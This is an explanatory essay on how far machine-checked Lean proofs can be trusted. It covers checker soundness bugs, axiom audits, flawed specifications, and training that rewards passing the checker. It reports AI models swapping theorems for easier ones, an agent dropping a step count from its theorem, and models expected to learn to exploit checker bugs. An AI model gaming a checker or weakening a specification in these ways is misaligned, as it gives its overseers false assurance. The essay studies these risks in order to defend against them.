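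Comparator would have stopped Hulin's bug, which requires malicious code to run in the same process as the kernel. According to the Lean (2026) notes for version 4.32.2, it didn't stop Kumar's bug, because the invalid definition survives the export. A consumer who uses comparator still has to trust the sandbox, comparator's code and the soundness of Lean's logic, and assume that no single proof can fool every checker in use.

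### Fermat's Last Theorem from an extra axiom

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a very short Lean "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean displayed the blue marks that normally indicate a checked theorem next to it. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* contrasts this "proof" with Anthropic's genuine formalisation, which runs to 13 million lines. Trail of Bits had found the underlying bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

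The kernel wasn't at fault. The bug was in a low-level function that takes a slice of a string. Lean has two versions of this function, a logical definition for use in proofs and compiled code for speed. They should always give the same result, but for some extreme inputs they didn't. Lean also has a feature called native evaluation, which lets a proof run compiled code and take the result as an axiom. If s is the slice, the contradiction has this form:

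```
s = a        by the logical definition
s = b        by an axiom, from running the compiled code
so  a = b    although a and b are different strings
```

Fermat's Last Theorem then follows, like any other statement.

The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The function could also read memory that the program had already released, and Lean's developers merged a fix for that about three hours after the report. Five days later, they made the compiled code agree with the logical definition. Both fixes are in version 4.34.0.

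Independent checkers can't confirm a proof that relies on native evaluation, because they can't repeat the computation without Lean's compiler. A consumer can still detect the problem by asking Lean to list the axioms that the theorem depends on. Most Lean proofs use at most three standard axioms. The list for the false proof contained a fourth, which recorded the result of native evaluation. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's checklist for people who announce new proofs, includes this test.

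An audit of axioms also catches unfinished proofs, since Lean's "sorry" command appears in the list of axioms. But it can't establish whether an unfamiliar axiom is true. Special J's faulty typing rule was an axiom that everyone could see, yet the error went unnoticed for years. The consumer also can't reject every extra axiom, because some are legitimate. For example, Rute (2025) mentions a benchmark that uses axioms in its problem statements. Rute also proposes a separate auditing tool, since the command that lists axioms is ordinary code that may have bugs.

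Native evaluation was already a known risk. When cmlsharp (2025) reported an earlier problem on a Lean forum, Eric Wieser replied that the feature "is well-known to have soundness bugs". People use it because compiled code can finish calculations that would take the kernel far too long. Since version 4.29.0, Lean has added a separate axiom for each such calculation, so a reader can at least see which results a proof relies on without a kernel check.

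### Sorted output with the wrong contents

Even if the checker is sound and the proof uses only standard axioms, the consumer can still be wrong about what the theorem means. The specification may be vacuous, meaning that every program satisfies it, or incomplete, meaning that it allows an output the consumer would reject.

An obvious specification for a routine that sorts a list of numbers is that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns the empty list satisfies this specification, because the empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The table uses the input 2, 1, 1 to show what happens as the consumer adds requirements.

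| Requirement on the output | A wrong output that passes |
|---|---|
| In ascending order | the empty list |
| In ascending order, and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| In ascending order, as long as the input, and containing the same values | 1, 2, 2 |
| In ascending order, and containing each value as often as the input does | none |

The third version looks right at first, and many test inputs wouldn't reveal the problem, because it fails only when a value is repeated.

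Vacuity usually comes from the precondition. Suppose the consumer wants the routine to work on non-empty lists without repeated values, and writes:

```
Pre(xs)  =  xs is not empty
            ∧  for all positions i and j:   xs[i] ≠ xs[j]
```

The precondition should have required i and j to be different positions. When i equals j, it requires a number to differ from itself, so no list meets it. The theorem "if Pre(xs), then the output is sorted" is therefore true of every program, and its proof takes a few lines.

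An AI can introduce such errors without intending to deceive. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that a language model may replace a statement with one that is easier to prove, without proving that the two are equivalent. The agent that worked on CertiCoq did this when it removed the step count from its theorem. A definition can hide the change, so if a theorem states that the output is "ordered", the reader also has to look up how the file defines that word. In Lean, a file can even redefine the notation used to state its theorems. A commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes in them are at least not adversarial.

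### Specifications written by language models

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, measured how well models write specifications. They gave each model the English description and a correct program for problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises, and asked it to write a specification in Rocq.

One problem is to sort only the numbers at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, and leave the others in place. For the input 5, 1, 3, 2, 8, 9, 4, the right output is 2, 1, 3, 4, 8, 9, 5. The experts' specification requires that the output contain the same numbers as the input, that the numbers at every third position be in order, and that the others stay where they are. Leaving out any of these three requirements would allow wrong outputs.

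A specification had to pass these tests:

1. Rocq accepts it as well formed.
2. A model can prove that it accepts the right output for the first test input, and then for all the others. There were about 756 test cases per problem on average.
3. No model finds a proof that it accepts any of ten wrong outputs.

Yang and colleagues got the wrong outputs by changing an operator in the correct program, such as a plus sign or a comparison, and running the altered program until it gave a wrong answer. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote specifications that passed for 46 of the 164 problems, or 28.05%. DeepSeek-V3.1's specifications passed for two, or 1.22%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

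Many of the failures reflect weak proving, so it does not follow that 72% of Gemini's specifications were wrong. When Yang and colleagues ran the second test on specifications that experts had written and reviewed, the best model completed the proofs for only 50 of the 164. They treat a failed proof as inconclusive. A pass is also inconclusive, because ten wrong outputs cover few of the possible errors, and the third test relies on a model to detect when a specification accepts one of them. The experiment shows that models often fail to produce a specification that anyone can confirm, but it does not measure how often the specifications are wrong.

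### Testing a specification before relying on it

The consumer can test a specification by checking whether it rejects right answers, which would make it too strict, or accepts wrong ones, which would make it too loose. Mutation generates wrong answers automatically by altering a correct program, but what it reveals depends on which alterations someone tries. Suppose a specification for a sorting routine demands only that the output be in ascending order. If a programmer reverses a comparison in the routine, it returns 3, 2, 1 instead of 1, 2, 3. The specification rejects this output and appears to work. If the programmer instead made the routine drop the last number, it would return 1, 2. The specification would accept this output, and the consumer would discover that it doesn't require every number to be kept.

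Proofs can replace some of these examples. Write Pre(x) for the precondition and Post(x, y) for the requirement on output y:

```
Not vacuous:     some x satisfies Pre(x)
Achievable:      for every x with Pre(x), some y satisfies Post(x, y)
Fully determined: for every x with Pre(x), at most one y satisfies Post(x, y)
```

The faulty precondition above fails the first of these conditions. The specification that requires only ascending order fails the last, because it allows both the empty list and 1, 1, 2 for the same input. The last condition is too strict for tasks with several good answers, such as assigning jobs to machines. For those tasks, the consumer can instead prove that the specification excludes particular mistakes, such as leaving out a job.

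A specification can pass all three and still be wrong. If someone writes "descending" instead of "ascending" in a sorting specification, it still allows exactly one output for each list, but that output is in the wrong order. Checking the specification against a single example of the intended output would reveal the mistake. Another option is to prove that the specification is equivalent to one written by an expert. This is more thorough, but the expert still has to write a specification, and Yang and colleagues point out that the equivalence proofs are so hard that models rarely complete them.

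*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that let several computers work together and whose core protocols had machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the proved protocols. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the proved part to the network, the disk or other software, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. These counts come from three research prototypes and include only the bugs the researchers found, but the fuzzing of lean-zip later showed the same pattern. In both cases the bugs were accidental, and the programmers had no reason to look for a weak point in the specification or the checker.

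### A producer rewarded for passing the check

Training may teach an AI to exploit bugs in the proof checker. Developers often train models to prove theorems by rewarding them whenever the checker accepts a proof, so a proof that exploits a bug gets the same reward as a valid one.

A search over many proof attempts can find checker flaws that honest users rarely trigger. Suppose that one proof attempt in a billion triggers a flaw in the checker. A thousand honest proofs have about one chance in a million of triggering it. A training run with a billion attempts has a 63% chance, and if one succeeds, the reward makes the model more likely to exploit the flaw again. A capable model can do better than chance by studying the checker's source code, much as OpenAI's models did when they looked for bugs.

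A passed check is then weakest as evidence for the hardest tasks. If a producer finds a real proof for 20% of tasks and an exploit for another 1%, about one accepted proof in 21 is false. If harder tasks reduce the share with real proofs to 1% and the exploit rate stays the same, half the accepted proofs are false. If no program can satisfy the specification, every accepted proof is false. Developers can therefore look for exploits by mixing statements they know to be false into the training tasks. Any accepted "proof" of such a statement reveals a flaw, although discarding the models that produce these proofs may favour models that recognise the false statements and avoid them.

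Max and Thomas, the two specialists who wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, have bet $256 on whether people will quickly catch flawed AI-generated proofs. Max wins if, within a year, an AI-generated proof of a significant result passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it, and anyone still needs at least 48 hours to find that it is flawed. Both expect models to cheat. Max thinks the cheating will soon get past expert reviewers, because training consistently produces models that cheat and those models keep getting more capable. He also notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its models found all their Lean bugs on request or came across some while trying to earn a reward.

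Thomas, who writes programs that extend Lean, accepts that more bugs will turn up but thinks people will spot the exploits. An exploit has to pass through the exported proof, a plain data file that can't run code, so investigators can load it safely and inspect it in many ways. An exploit that gets past the kernel also tends to fail elsewhere. For example, Lean immediately rejects the invalid definition from the Collatz file if it is written as ordinary Lean source. Thomas worries more about volume, because a small exploit is easy to find in a small file but might go unnoticed in a hundred million lines.

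The strongest reason to prefer a checker to human review is that people can improve a checker permanently. Once Lean's developers fix a bug and add a test for it, that exploit fails for every later proof. They can also add defences against bugs that nobody has found yet. According to the Lean (2026) notes for version 4.34.0, the kernel now re-checks definitions that it generates itself, which it previously accepted without checking. Human reviewers, by contrast, get tired, new ones repeat old mistakes, and a persuasive AI might talk them into approving something they should reject. The many bugs found in 2026 are alarming for anyone who relied on earlier versions, but the same AI models that could attack the kernel are also helping to repair it.

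This argument applies to the checker and the list of permitted axioms, which stay the same from one program to the next. It applies much less to specifications, because every new task needs a new one and somebody has to judge whether it matches what the consumer wants. Thomas concedes that his analysis barely addresses mistakes in the trusted statement. As checkers get harder to fool, a producer that is rewarded for passing will gain more from looking for gaps in the specification, which it can exploit with a valid proof.
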